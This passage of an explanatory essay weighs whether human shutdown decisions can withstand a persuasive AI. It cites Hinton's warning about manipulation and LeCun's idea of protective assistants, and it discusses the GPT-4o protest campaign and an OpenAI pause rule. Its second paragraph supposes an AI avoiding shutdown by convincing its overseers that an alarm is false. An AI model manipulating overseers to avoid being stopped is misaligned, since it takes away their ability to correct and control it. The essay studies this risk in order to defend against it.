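All four claims leave the final decision to a person. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks this may be their weakest part. In a 2023 interview on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, he answered the objection by saying that advanced systems would be very good at manipulating people, because they would have learned how from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli.

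If Hinton is right, an AI could avoid being switched off by convincing the person in charge that the alarm was false or that stopping would do more harm than continuing. It wouldn't need to disable its switch or escape to another machine, so even a well-isolated system could do this, as long as somebody read what it wrote. The behaviour would also be hard to recognise, because an honest system might say the same things when the alarm really was false.

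LeCun expects people to have their own AI assistants, at least as clever as the systems trying to persuade them, which will block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Such an assistant could help against a stranger's AI. It is less useful to an engineer whose job is to listen to the suspect system, and it fails if it is another copy of the same model.

Hinton and LeCun are both predicting what future systems will do, and the closest evidence comes from the campaign to save GPT-4o. Many of the protesters had become attached to the model through ordinary conversation, and no one has shown that it tried to recruit them. So people will defend a system that they have merely enjoyed talking to. That makes Hinton's worry more plausible, but the protesters had no reason to think GPT-4o was dangerous, while an engineer handling a serious alarm would have reason to think the system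 was.

A company can prepare for this by deciding in advance what happens when its staff are unsure. OpenAI's rule, for example, is that staff should pause an activity unless they can quickly show that a serious alert is false. A persuasive system would then have to convince staff that nothing was wrong, because if they were undecided they would pause the activity.
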